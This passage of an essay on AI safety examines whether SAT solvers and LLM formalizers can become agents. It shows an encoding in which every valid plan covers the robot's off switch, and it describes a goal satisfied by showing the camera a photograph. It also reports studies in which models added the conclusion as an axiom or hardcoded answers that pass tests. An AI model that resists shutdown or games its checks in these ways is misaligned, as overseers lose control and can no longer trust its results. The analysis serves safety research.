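- Someone has to specify how good each outcome is.

According to this answer, anyone who could do all four would already have solved alignment and much of the problem of building capable AI.

These difficulties don't all protect people equally. Someone without a good way to rank outcomes could still give the solver a simple goal, such as the session's example of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. The questioner supposed that the system they had in mind would manage this but would almost certainly destroy the world while doing so. The difficulty of stating what people value therefore makes a world formula unsafe to use. Only the difficulty of describing the world prevents a harmful plan, by making the formula hard to write, and that difficulty would shrink if a program could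 learn the description from data, as one commenter on Skalse's post hoped.

### Programs are also physical

One commenter objected to Skalse's distinction by arguing that no optimiser is purely computational. On this view, a SAT algorithm is an abstract procedure that never runs itself. Instead, a machine runs, and its physical states correspond to the algorithm's steps. The commenter concluded that the machine is always an environmental optimiser because it rearranges matter in and around itself, and that engineers only try to confine it to a small part of the world.

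Yudkowsky made the physical part of this point in 2008. The gravity of a spinning hard drive moves objects outside the room, if only by the width of a neutron, and in a chaotic world such tiny differences can grow into large ones. A superintelligence whose goal was to affect the world only through its answers could therefore never achieve that goal.

But a system can affect its environment without optimising it. As another commenter replied, an environmental optimiser has to systematically bring about a certain state of its environment. A computer running a SAT solver warms the air around it, but the solver doesn't choose its steps to reach any particular temperature. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay recalled that programmers could make the large hard drives of earlier decades inch across the floor, and even raced them. The drives shook anyway, but they moved towards a finish line only when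 somebody chose commands to make them do so.

Skalse answers by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other also solves linear programs, but tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. The two are plainly different, and since the first may well be the better solver, power doesn't explain the difference.

Another complaint was that Skalse's definition depends on what counts as the environment. He treats a reinforcement learner's environment as whatever it runs in, which may be a simulation on the same computer, but the equivalent for a SAT solver is unclear. The simplest solution is to name the environment each time. A program that has mastered a simulated warehouse is an environmental optimiser with respect to the simulation, but may have no influence on any real warehouse.

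The objector is right that the separation between a program and its surroundings is never perfect. Skalse agreed that people should examine possible leaks case by case. The term "computational optimiser" describes how a program chooses its outputs and doesn't guarantee that the machine running it is safe.

### Training and inspection

One commenter agreed with Skalse that a computational optimiser won't generally rewrite itself into an environmental one, but pointed out that a training procedure could make the change. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, makes many small changes to a network's numbers, each meant to improve its score. The commenter expected many cases in which training first produces a computational optimiser and later an environmental one.

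An ordinary SAT solver does no training of this kind. It learns clauses, but these only restate what the formula already implies. The closest parallel is the automatic tuning of the auction solver SATFC, where a process outside the solver also selected among options. But every option was a setting of a known search procedure, and none gave the solver access to anything new. A coding agent that rewrites a solver to make it faster, like the one that wrote Janota and Olšák's program, chooses from a far wider range because it can add any code.

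A participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter thought that constraint solvers were safe because they are transparent. If you pause one mid-search and examine its state, you can predict exactly what it will do next, though you can hardly predict the final result. On this view, an agent could emerge only inside a search that is harder to inspect, such as one that uses neural networks.

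One can also pause a neural network and predict its next multiplication, so predictable steps can't be the whole difference between it and a SAT solver. The solver is more transparent because everything in its memory has a definite meaning. Someone who paused the parcel search at horizon 3 might find the learned clause ¬putB@2, which they could translate with the encoder's notes and check against the formula. Nobody has comparable notes for the millions of numbers in a neural network.

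This makes a hidden agent inside the solver unlikely, but it helps much less in judging the plan the solver will produce. A person can check any one clause but can't take in several million. Inspecting the solver also doesn't show where its answer will go, because its memory looks the same whether the output is connected to a printer or a motor.

### One formula, three uses

The parcel formula lets us keep the solver fixed and change only what surrounds it. Suppose three companies buy the same solver and use the same description of the robot and the parcel.

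The first company prints the solver's plan. An employee reads "pick up the parcel, go to room B, put it down" and decides what to do with the plan.

The second company connects the output to the robot's motors. A participant in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, argued that replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" turns any tool into an agent, if planning can be separated from displaying and executing. Planning can be separated in this way with a SAT solver, and the replacement may take only a few lines of code.

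The third company adds sensors. After every step, a control program reads the positions of the robot and the parcel, replaces the clauses for the initial state with clauses for those positions, and runs the solver again, starting from horizon 1. The robot carries out the first action of the new plan, and the cycle repeats until the parcel is in room B.

As long as nothing goes wrong, the second and third robots behave identically. But suppose the parcel slips out of the robot's grip as it leaves room A.

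| Use | Parts around the solver | After the parcel slips |
|---|---|---|
| Answer printed | screen, reader | whoever is carrying the parcel decides what to do |
| Answer sent to motors | motors | the robot opens its empty grip in room B and stops |
| Formula updated and re-solved | motors, sensors, control program | the robot goes back for the parcel and delivers it in step 6 |

In the third case, the solver finds no plan at horizons 1, 2 or 3. At horizon 4 it finds a new plan, which is to go back to A, pick up the parcel, go to B and put it down. If a colleague took the parcel out of the robot's grip and returned it to room A, the loop would make the robot fetch it again, although no clause represents colleagues. This persistence also depends on how far the control program may extend the horizon, since the robot would stop trying if the limit were three steps.

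Skalse's definition requires a system to push its environment robustly in some direction. The third system does this within its two rooms, while the second does so only as long as its encoding is accurate. The first is only a computational optimiser, unless the employee follows every instruction and types in what happened afterwards. The employee would then be acting in place of the motors and sensors, and the result would be a slower version of the third system. Bostrom similarly observes that an oracle can replace a system that carries out commands if the user asks it for the steps and then follows them.

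Another participant in the discussion about tools and agents objected to treating planning and acting as completely separate. The third system partly supports this objection, because each plan depends on what the last action did. But the solver still returns an assignment at an identifiable moment, and a programmer can insert a pause there.

The solver runs the same code in all three companies, so if the third system is an agent and the first isn't, agency must belong to the arrangement of solver, encoding, motors, sensors and control program, not to the solver itself. This agent is also very limited. It can overcome interference with the parcel but can't foresee it, and it would do nothing to stop the colleague from switching the system off.

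### An off switch in the formula

A richer encoding could change that. Viliam, a commenter on Skalse's post, argued that the most useful computational optimisers would also be environmental ones. People who want a cure for cancer, for example, want a system that also understands pain, cost and public outrage, so that it can rule out unacceptable cures. But the more such a system can model, the more likely it is to model itself. Once it can work out that nobody will be cured if people turn it off too early, staying on becomes part of solving the problem.

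The parcel formula can show the same effect with a few extra clauses. Suppose the author adds a fact called *power*, which every action requires, and gives the robot an action that covers its off switch. A colleague will switch the robot off at the end of step 2 unless the switch is covered by then.

The three-step plan no longer works, because the robot would have no power for step 3. The shortest plans now have four steps, and there are exactly two. The robot covers the switch either before it fetches the parcel or right after picking it up. Any correct solver, including one that checks every assignment in order, must therefore return a plan that prevents the colleague from switching the robot off.

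The plan interferes with the colleague because the author described the interruption, included an action that prevents it, and set a goal that the robot can't reach otherwise. The solver isn't protecting itself, since *power* is a numbered variable like any other, and the robot it refers to may be in a different building. Any search that finds a plan for the new formula, however weak, will include the interference, and even a stronger search wouldn't have produced it from the original parcel formula.

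This supports Skalse's claim that Bostrom's argument is missing a step, and suggests what the step might be. A search can produce plans for staying in operation if its model includes how people could stop it and how to prevent them. An author might add such facts for good reasons, since a plan that leaves out the off switch is less realistic. In the parcel example, the author could rule out the unwanted plans by adding, for each time point, a clause that requires the switch to stay uncovered. The formula would then have no solution at any horizon, and the robot would deliver nothing unless the colleague agreed to wait.

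## What would change if hard formulas could be solved quickly

Solver speed makes no difference to safety for some of the formulas in the previous sections. A faster solver would return the same three actions for the parcel problem, and even a very slow one would find the plan that covers the off switch. But speed matters for the code-breaking formula, which already contains everything an attacker needs. The key's owner is safe only because no known solver would finish in time.

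*What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats the loss of this protection as a game. 3-SAT allows at most three variables per clause but is still NP-complete, so a fast method for it would solve every problem in NP quickly. Several participants immediately thought of code-breaking. One suggested anonymously proving to banks that the method exists, then publishing it a year or two later to give everyone time to change their systems.

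The same participant also thought that a fast method would make a dangerous AI comparatively easy to build. Shah's world formula still required somebody to write down how the world works, but the participant argued that the solver could infer this from data.

### Learning and planning as two queries

The argument uses two queries. The first is a search for a model, meaning a program of at most a given size that reproduces the recorded observations within a given error and number of steps. The second is a search for actions that would, according to that model, bring about a chosen outcome. The participant called these "efficient learning" and "efficient planning", and thought a system with both would act like an intelligence.

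The first query is in NP because a proposed model can be checked quickly by running it on each observation and comparing the results. The query can be written as a formula by representing the model as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits, such as "and". One group of variables specifies which function each gate computes and where its two inputs come from. Another group represents each gate's output on each observation. The clauses require each gate's output to follow from its function and inputs, and the circuit's final outputs to match the observed ones. A satisfying assignment therefore describes a circuit that fits the data. To find the smallest such circuit, a control program lowers the limit on the number of gates until the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

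Suppose nobody has written the table of actions for the parcel robot. Instead, the robot tries actions at random, and sensors record the five facts before and after each attempt. With enough of these records, the smallest circuit that fits them should contain the knowledge that the author supplied in the original encoding, for example that goAB takes the robot from room A to room B and that picking up a parcel works only in the room where the parcel is. For the second query, the compiler copies this circuit once per time step, fixes the starting situation and the goal, and leaves the actions open. It needs no frame axioms, because the circuit computes all five facts at every step, including those that stay the same.

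Scott Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) had already described the learning half. Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks a fast method for NP-complete problems would do far more than improve airline timetables, which he complains is what people expect of it. It could quickly find the smallest circuits that output the history of the stock market, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. People might analyse these circuits to get rich, retrace evolution or even generate another Shakespeare play. He writes that "we would be almost like gods" if knowing something amounted to knowing its shortest efficient description.

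A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that a circuit fitted to such data would be useful. Someone replied with the example of the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If the list continued for another hundred numbers, the smallest circuit that fit it would compute the numbers from this rule rather than store them. The same person admitted that nobody knows whether stock prices or Shakespeare's plays have such a simple explanation. But if the data contain any regularity, the shortest description will use it.

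Solving hard formulas quickly would remove much of the protection that a narrow encoding provides. A learned circuit represents whatever helps it reproduce the record. If the record shows colleagues switching robots off and what stops them, the circuit may represent both, even though nobody chose to include them.

### How many observations are enough

A circuit that fits every past observation could still fail on the next one. Aaronson discusses when such a circuit will also fit new observations in a later essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The relevant theory is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

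The learner sees *m* examples, drawn independently at random from some source, each with the correct yes-or-no answer. It considers a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is right. It is willing to accept an error rate ε on future examples and a probability δ that the whole procedure fails. Suppose that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all *m* examples will be right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future examples from the same source. This is often called the Occam bound, after *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, although Aaronson credits the version for finite sets to Valiant.

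In the proof, a candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples. The chance that a particular bad candidate fits all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

A circuit described in 10,000 bits can have about 450 gates, with four bits for each gate's function and nine for each of its two inputs. There are at most 2^10,000 such circuits, so ln|H| is about 6,931. If ε and δ are both 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and the learner needs 100 × 6,936, or about 694,000 examples.

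Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion adds only about 1,600 examples, but reducing the error rate to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten. The number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the circuit's description, even though the number of possible circuits grows exponentially, which is why small circuits are useful. Storing 694,000 arbitrary yes-or-no answers takes 694,000 bits, so a 10,000-bit circuit that gets them all right must reflect some pattern in them.

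The bound gives the number of examples but no method for finding the circuit, which can be the hard part. According to Aaronson, for some kinds of data, any polynomial-time method for finding a rule that fits would also break widely used cryptosystems. A fast SAT solver would remove this obstacle.

### When the system acts on what it has learned

The guarantee holds only if future examples come from the same source as past ones. Aaronson considers this the theory's most serious drawback. He says the theory describes a student preparing for an exam with last year's problems better than it describes Einstein. The examples must also be independent. A sensor that takes one reading per second collects 694,000 readings in about eight days, but most will closely resemble the previous reading, so they provide far less information than 694,000 independent examples would.

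Once the system starts to plan, it changes the source of its data. The robot gathered its original data by acting at random, but the second query searches for the unusual sequences of actions that reach the goal. It will also find sequences that only appear to reach the goal because the circuit predicts their effects incorrectly.

Suppose there are a million plans, of which 100 would work, and the circuit misjudges 1% of the plans that would work and 1% of those that wouldn't. It approves 99 working plans and about 10,000 that would fail. A solver that returns an arbitrary approved plan will therefore return a bad one about 99 times in 100, even though the circuit is 99% accurate.

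Other people's reactions can change the data too. In the LessWrong discussion, someone pointed out that if several traders had fast solvers, the historical regularities in the stock market would probably disappear, because each trader's circuit would have learned from a market where nobody else was using one.

The system could then record the results of its actions and run both queries again. The participant who proposed the two queries thought it would need only a little more machinery to choose its own experiments. Repeated correction may work well in practice, as it did for the robot that replanned after dropping its parcel. But the Occam bound no longer guarantees that it will, and the system has to make mistakes in the real world before it can learn from them.

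### Questions about probability

The planning query in the discussion was for actions that would produce an outcome with at least a certain probability, which is a problem that goes beyond NP. Suppose a delivery depends on 50 uncertain facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Checking a plan's exact chance of success requires counting how many of the 2⁵⁰ combinations it works in, whereas SAT only requires deciding whether at least one satisfying assignment exists. Counting problems of this kind belong to a class called #P ("sharp P"), and most researchers think they are harder than NP, since nobody knows a short proof of the count that a program could check quickly.

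The post that opened the discussion overlooked this difference when it listed exact inference in Bayesian networks among the problems a 3-SAT method would solve. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain facts influence one another, with probabilities attached, and computing an exact probability from it is in general a counting problem.

The difference provides little protection, because an estimate is usually enough. The planner could draw 1,000 random combinations of the 50 facts and ask for a single plan that works in at least 900 of them. The encoder gives each combination its own copy of the formula, as with the parcel that could start in either of two rooms, and then adds clauses that count the successes. The result is an ordinary SAT formula. An argument like the proof of the Occam bound shows how large the sample must be to reliably estimate a plan's overall chance of success.

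Rare events are harder to deal with. If a plan causes a disaster in one case out of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including such a case. If the sample includes none, the planner would treat the plan as safe, even if the planner's author had told it to avoid disasters.

### What people would still have to specify

Another participant in *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* objected that a fast solver answers only precisely defined questions, and that nobody can define intelligence rigorously enough to ask the solver for it. The reply was that no such definition is needed, because the solver would be a component of the AI and the two queries it has to answer are already precise.

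That reply works for the learning query, but the planning query still needs a goal. The objector asked how the system would specify the outcome, and was told that any property of the outcome would do. But the property has to be a condition on something in the circuit, and the circuit represents sensor readings. If the reading for parcelB comes from a camera in room B, a plan that puts a photograph of the parcel in front of the camera satisfies the goal. Someone writing the encoding by hand can leave out actions that interfere with the camera, but a circuit learned from a broad enough record may include them.

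Somebody could choose a different property, but this raises the other main objection, that a fast solver makes AI easier to build without making a good goal easier to state. Participants called an AI whose goals are good for people "friendly AI". The proponent of the two queries agreed that a fast solver would help much more with building an unfriendly one. The solver would take over the work of describing the world, but someone would still have to choose what to aim for.

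One person hoped to use the solver for that choice too, by searching for short phrases that a simulated human would classify as insights into the problem of friendly AI. A critic feared that many of the phrases would be "mindhacks", which exploit the reader's mind without containing any insight. The proposer's safeguards included a strict length limit, a random selection from the 100,000 best phrases and review by a team. These might help, but the search would still select for the simulated human's approval, the same difficulty that arose for Drexler's models of human approval.

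### How fast is fast enough

Knowing whether P equals NP would not by itself settle whether solvers are safe, because that question concerns how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large. Aaronson gives the example of a running time of 1.000000001ⁿ, which is exponential but comes to only about 1.1 steps when *n* = 100 million. His opposite example is n^10,000, a polynomial running time that has more than 3,000 digits even when *n* = 2. In Aaronson's view, people care about definite statements on problems of realistic size, and they use general statements about growth as shorthand for them.

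The circuit query shows how much the exponent in the running time matters. With 450 gates and 694,000 examples, the formula needs about 312 million variables for the gate outputs alone. If n is that number of variables, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would finish n² steps in a tenth of a second, but n⁴ steps would take about 300 million years. An algorithm with either running time would prove that P equals NP, but only the n² algorithm would make the thought experiment practical.

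Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, argues that it is reasonable to conjecture that P does not equal NP. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he calls it a common misunderstanding that this would prevent computers from ever replacing human mathematicians. He sees no reason why a computer couldn't simulate a brain, and P ≠ NP doesn't rule it out. If P ≠ NP, machines that surpassed us would still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, as we do.

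### Doing without exact answers

Some critics of the idea of very powerful AI have nevertheless based their arguments on computational complexity. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that designing intelligence might get harder with the square of the level reached. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, reconstructs the general argument as follows. Most important tasks are NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gain only slightly more from them, and these small gains will never add up to much.

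Gwern disputes nearly every step of this argument. The hardness results apply to methods that must find the exact answer even in the worst case, and most tasks don't require that. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and they have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, if a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way, its owner can put barcodes on the floor for it to read.

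Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo's rating implied an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Go is especially hard for the critics to explain, because deciding who can win from a given position is PSPACE-hard on boards of arbitrary size. Programs beat the best human players anyway, because they can do so without playing perfectly.

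Gwern quotes Aaronson making the same point about a robot takeover. The robots would only need to be smarter than people, with imperfect heuristics better than the ones people evolved, and wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten such an uprising but wouldn't guarantee it.

None of this shows that AI will become dangerous. A small advantage may count for less in business or war than in chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. But the essay does establish that complexity classes alone can't settle the question. As Gwern says, anyone who wants to derive a limit on AI from them would have to show in detail how computing power translates into performance on particular tasks and then into economic or military results.

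### How much protection is left

Learned systems already answer approximate versions of both queries. Training a neural network replaces the search for the smallest circuit. It adjusts a very large network until the network fits the data fairly well, and nobody expects the result to be the smallest possible.

The Occam bound gives no useful guarantee for such networks. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, its description takes 2.8 trillion bits. Applied roughly, with the same ε and δ as before, the bound would require about 194 trillion examples. GPT-3's training text contained about 410 billion tokens (words or parts of words), yet it could answer questions and write essays that were not in that text. The bound gives an amount of data that is enough for a guarantee, but a system can learn useful things from far less.

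Planning no longer requires an exact solver either. The coding agent that wrote Janota and Olšák's SMT solver completed a long programming task without anyone first listing the relevant facts and actions. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, chooses its moves with a search guided by a neural network. Such systems make mistakes that a correct SAT solver would not. But no human has to describe the domain for them, and they already share that feature with the fast solver, where it was the cause for alarm.

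The slowness of SAT solvers protects people much less from AI in general than from SAT solvers, because a developer who finds exact search too slow can train a neural network instead. The slowness still prevents anyone from running the two queries exactly on a large body of data, and a practical fast algorithm would be a drastic change.

Computational hardness gives the most protection in cryptography. Cryptographers choose problems they believe are hard in almost every case, and a guessed key with most of its digits right is normally useless. Machine learning has made little progress against well-designed ciphers. Even so, Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency has often avoided the mathematics, for example by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and stealing keys.

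## When a language model writes the encoding

In most of the examples so far, a person decided what the encoding would contain. If a solver's safety depends on that decision, it matters who makes it, and today that may be a language model. Researchers call a language model in this role a formalizer. The approach goes back to 2023 systems such as SatLM, Logic-LM and LLM+P. The language model interprets a request written in ordinary words, and the solver does the searching, which language models do unreliably.

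### From a request to an answer

Suppose that someone types "please get the parcel from room A to room B". A typical pipeline then has five steps.

1. The program passes the request to a language model, sometimes with a description of the available actions.
2. The model writes an encoding. For planning this is often PDDL. For problems with numbers it may be SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers, and for problems with preferences it may be Python code that builds a MaxSAT formula.
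3. The program runs a solver on the encoding.
4. If the encoding doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model, which tries again up to a fixed number of times.
5. The program turns the solver's output into a plan and shows it to the user or passes it on to a machine.

None of these steps requires a person to read the encoding.

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what the solver contributes. Six jobs, numbered 0 to 5, must run one at a time in slots 0 to 7. Job 5 must come before jobs 0 and 4, and jobs 2 and 3 must come before job 1. Each job also has a preferred deadline, with a penalty for missing it. When asked for a schedule directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put job 1 before job 2, which breaks a rule. When asked to write MaxSAT code instead, it produced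 a program whose schedule broke no rules and missed only job 1's deadline, which no schedule could meet.

The request also included a tie-breaking rule that selects the earliest of several schedules with the same penalty, comparing them job by job. The solver's schedule leaves slot 0 empty and runs job 0 in slot 4. Running the jobs in the order 5, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 from slot 0 also misses only job 1's deadline, and it runs job 0 in slot 1. The model's code therefore apparently omitted the tie-breaking rule or implemented it incorrectly. The solver could not detect the error because its guarantee covers only the problem as the model encoded it, a limit that Orvalho and colleagues acknowledge.

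### How often the encodings run and how often they are right

An encoding can fail to run, or it can run and give a wrong answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes that researchers usually report the two rates separately, and they can differ widely.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 planning problems from 13 domains. The actions were already in PDDL, so the models only had to write the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A small model, Llama 3.1-8B, produced readable PDDL in 76.3% of cases, but the planner found a plan for only 9.7% of those. Training the model on examples raised these figures to 85.7% and 80.1%.

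Letting the trained model use the planner's error messages to repair its work raised the second figure only to 80.7%. In a typical repair, the model has forgotten to state that a road connects two places, the planner finds no plan, and the model adds the road. This is the right correction if the request mentioned the road. But every test problem had a solution, so the experiment could not test what happens when no plan exists. If the parcel robot faces a closed door that no action can open, repeating repairs until the planner finds a plan could lead the model to declare the door open.

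Orvalho and colleagues measured how preferences affect accuracy. They took 75 problems about scheduling, choosing unconnected points in a network, and covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Each problem came in four versions, one without preferences and three with different sets of them. An answer counted only if it obeyed every rule and was as good as the best answer under a reference encoding, which the models never saw. With a step in which the model first outlined its encoding, the results were:

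| Version | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 72 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| First set of preferences | 63 of 75 | 47 of 75 |
| Second set | 30 of 75 | 42 of 75 |
| Third set | 24 of 75 | 39 of 75 |

These totals still far exceed what the models managed when asked for answers directly. GPT-5.5 got 29 of the 300 right that way, and Gemini got 34. The failures in the table include programs that crashed or ran out of time as well as unfaithful encodings.

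A single extra sentence in a problem description can make a language model's encoding less reliable. For *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote 100 constraints for a block-stacking domain and 100 for a domain about finding a coin in a house, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." The models received the names of the actions and had to write the rest of the encoding, and a separate program checked each plan against a correct description. Adding a constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, lost around 30%.

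When the models could revise their code after error messages, most of the remaining errors were in meaning, such as a constraint missing from the encoding. Huang and colleagues also replaced all the names in the blocks problems with nonsense words. The formalizers coped with this on problems without an extra constraint, but on problems with one their performance fell by two thirds or more. This suggests that they handle standard problems well partly because the structure is familiar.

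Using a solver did not always help. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models that wrote plans directly did better overall than those that wrote encodings, with or without constraints, although those that wrote encodings held up better on problems with 50 blocks.

A correct plan can also come from an incorrect encoding. Huang and colleagues checked 20 samples for this, found no cases and called the rate negligible. But if one correct plan in ten came from an incorrect encoding, 20 samples would still contain no such case about 12% of the time.

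### Errors that the solver cannot notice

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked whether models mistranslate a problem to get a valid proof. They used 303 logic exercises, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Lean checks whether the conclusion follows from the axioms but not whether the axioms match the English.

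In some tests, Kim and colleagues asked the model to prove the conclusion in one run and disprove it in another. At most one of these is possible with consistent, faithful axioms, so success at both is a warning sign. Such double successes were uncommon, and many came from faulty exercises. When GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the axioms and the proof together, 87% to 99% of their outputs compiled, and they usually reported failure when they could not find an honest proof.

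The results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the task in two and told the model not to change its axioms while working on the proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it made mistakes in the original translation, which this comparison can't detect. In another test, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and a second language model checking the work missed the error.

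The same kind of mistake can have different effects in planning than in theorem proving. If a model writes two contradictory axioms, every statement follows from them and any proof succeeds. Two contradictory constraints in a planning formula rule out every plan, which is inconvenient but safe. Omissions are worse in planning, because each missing constraint allows plans that the user wanted to exclude, as with the hand-made errors in the parcel encoding.

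*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of how a small change in translation can make a theorem trivial. The theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. If a model swaps the order of "some" and "every", the statement becomes "for every point there is some point with a value at least as high", which is true of any function because each point can be compared with itself. The version counted as faithful also requires the set to be nonempty, a condition the English sentence leaves out. A formalizer therefore has to work out what the writer meant as well as translate the words.

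Translating legal texts causes similar problems. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with the SMT solver Z3, found that the translation step can introduce incorrect assumptions, and warns that improving scores may reduce faithfulness.

Researchers have proposed partial remedies. The system in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it, because a model may otherwise choose one of several readings without flagging the ambiguity. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes translating the encoding back into English, encoding that English again, and using a solver to check whether the two encodings are equivalent. If they aren't, some meaning changed in translation. The check can still miss errors, because if the first translation drops a requirement,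 the English made from it will lack that requirement too, and so will the second encoding.

### When the model solves the problem first

A formalizer is supposed to leave the search to the solver. Many formalizers are now reasoning models, which write a long passage of reasoning, called a trace, before the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined these traces and found that the models usually try to solve the problem themselves.

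The study collected 2,000 outputs from three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems involved scheduling meetings in calendars, planning a day of meetings in different places, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. Some programs had to use PDDL or Z3, where a solver does the search, and others had to be in ordinary Python, where the model has to program the search. The models were told to let the program solve the problem. Another language model labelled the traces and agreed with a human on 103 of 110 sample paragraphs.

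In 85% of the traces, the model assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns, which is the solver's job. These passages made up 24% of all the reasoning text, and in 77% of traces they contained a complete answer. This work was mostly wasted, because the program usually solved the problem again from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) copied some or all of the answer from the trace.

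Amonkar and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a small seating problem. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Suppose the model reaches the order Ann, Bob, Cy in its trace.

| Type of program | What it might do here | Number | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | print "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
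| Partly fixed | put Ann in chair 1 and search for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | search in an order that finds this seating first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | search under all the constraints | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

A hardcoded program gives no more assurance than the model's own reasoning, though its output looks like the result of a search. Tests that check only the output can't detect hardcoding, and all 26 hardcoded programs with a correct answer passed. Of the 47 hardcoded programs, 40 came from GPT-OSS using Python to plan meetings.

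A harder problem is that when the answer in the trace was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer, although they had apparently copied nothing. The same misunderstanding probably shaped both the trace and the program. A model that overlooks the rule about Cy may seat him in chair 1 in its trace and also leave the rule out of the program. The program still performs a real search, and its result is correct for the encoding, but the encoding is wrong. Agreement between a trace and a program from the same model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

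Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the details worked better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and places in the two kinds of meeting problem with labels such as Person1 and T1, and gave the real values only to the finished program. This reduced the behaviour by 97% without lowering accuracy. A model that is never given the values can't copy an answer into its program, but it can still misunderstand the rules.

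### Encodings that are too broad

All these experiments began with a problem whose limits were already set. Jiang and colleagues supplied complete actions, Huang and colleagues supplied the actions' names, and Kim and colleagues supplied a list of premises. The researchers could then check the results against a known answer. Such tests measure how often an encoding is unfaithful to the given problem, but not how often a model faithfully encodes a problem that was posed more broadly than anyone intended.

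A manager might tell a formalizer to make sure that the parcel reaches room B, without listing the permitted actions. The model can draw on a lot of information about offices, so it might add the person in the doorway and the off switch from the earlier examples, along with the actions of pushing and covering. These additions may all be true and relevant, and the encoding might get full marks on an accuracy test because nothing in it misdescribes the office or the request.

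People who write encodings by hand have a reason to keep them narrow, because every extra action takes work. This has given some unplanned protection. A language model can write sixty actions almost as easily as six, and the more realistic the user wants the plan to be, the more reason there is to include the extra actions.

The argument in *Tools want to become agents* starts from a request for the best realistic plan within the user's resources, including energy, money and social power. A formalizer that listed those resources, including the AI system itself, would be following the instructions.

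Kim and colleagues' results are slight evidence that models may widen a problem unprompted. In 17 of the 105 cases where GPT-5 added axioms, it added common knowledge that was not in the premises. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof. Logic exercises are very different from an office robot's tasks, but the pattern is worrying because the model added material when it could not reach the goal with what it had.

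Better formalizers will make fewer translation errors, and newer models may already do better than those in these studies. But fewer errors would not make broad encodings rarer. A faithful encoding of a dangerously broad request is more dangerous than a faulty one, because the plan is more likely to work. Researchers could measure how broad encodings are by giving models open-ended requests and having the users mark every action in the resulting encodings that they would not have allowed.

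### Who reads the encoding

A person could catch both kinds of failure by reading what the model wrote. Huang and colleagues see this as a benefit of formalizers, since people can audit a formal description before an agent acts. The parcel domain fits in a six-row table, and a manager reading it would probably object to a seventh row called "push person".

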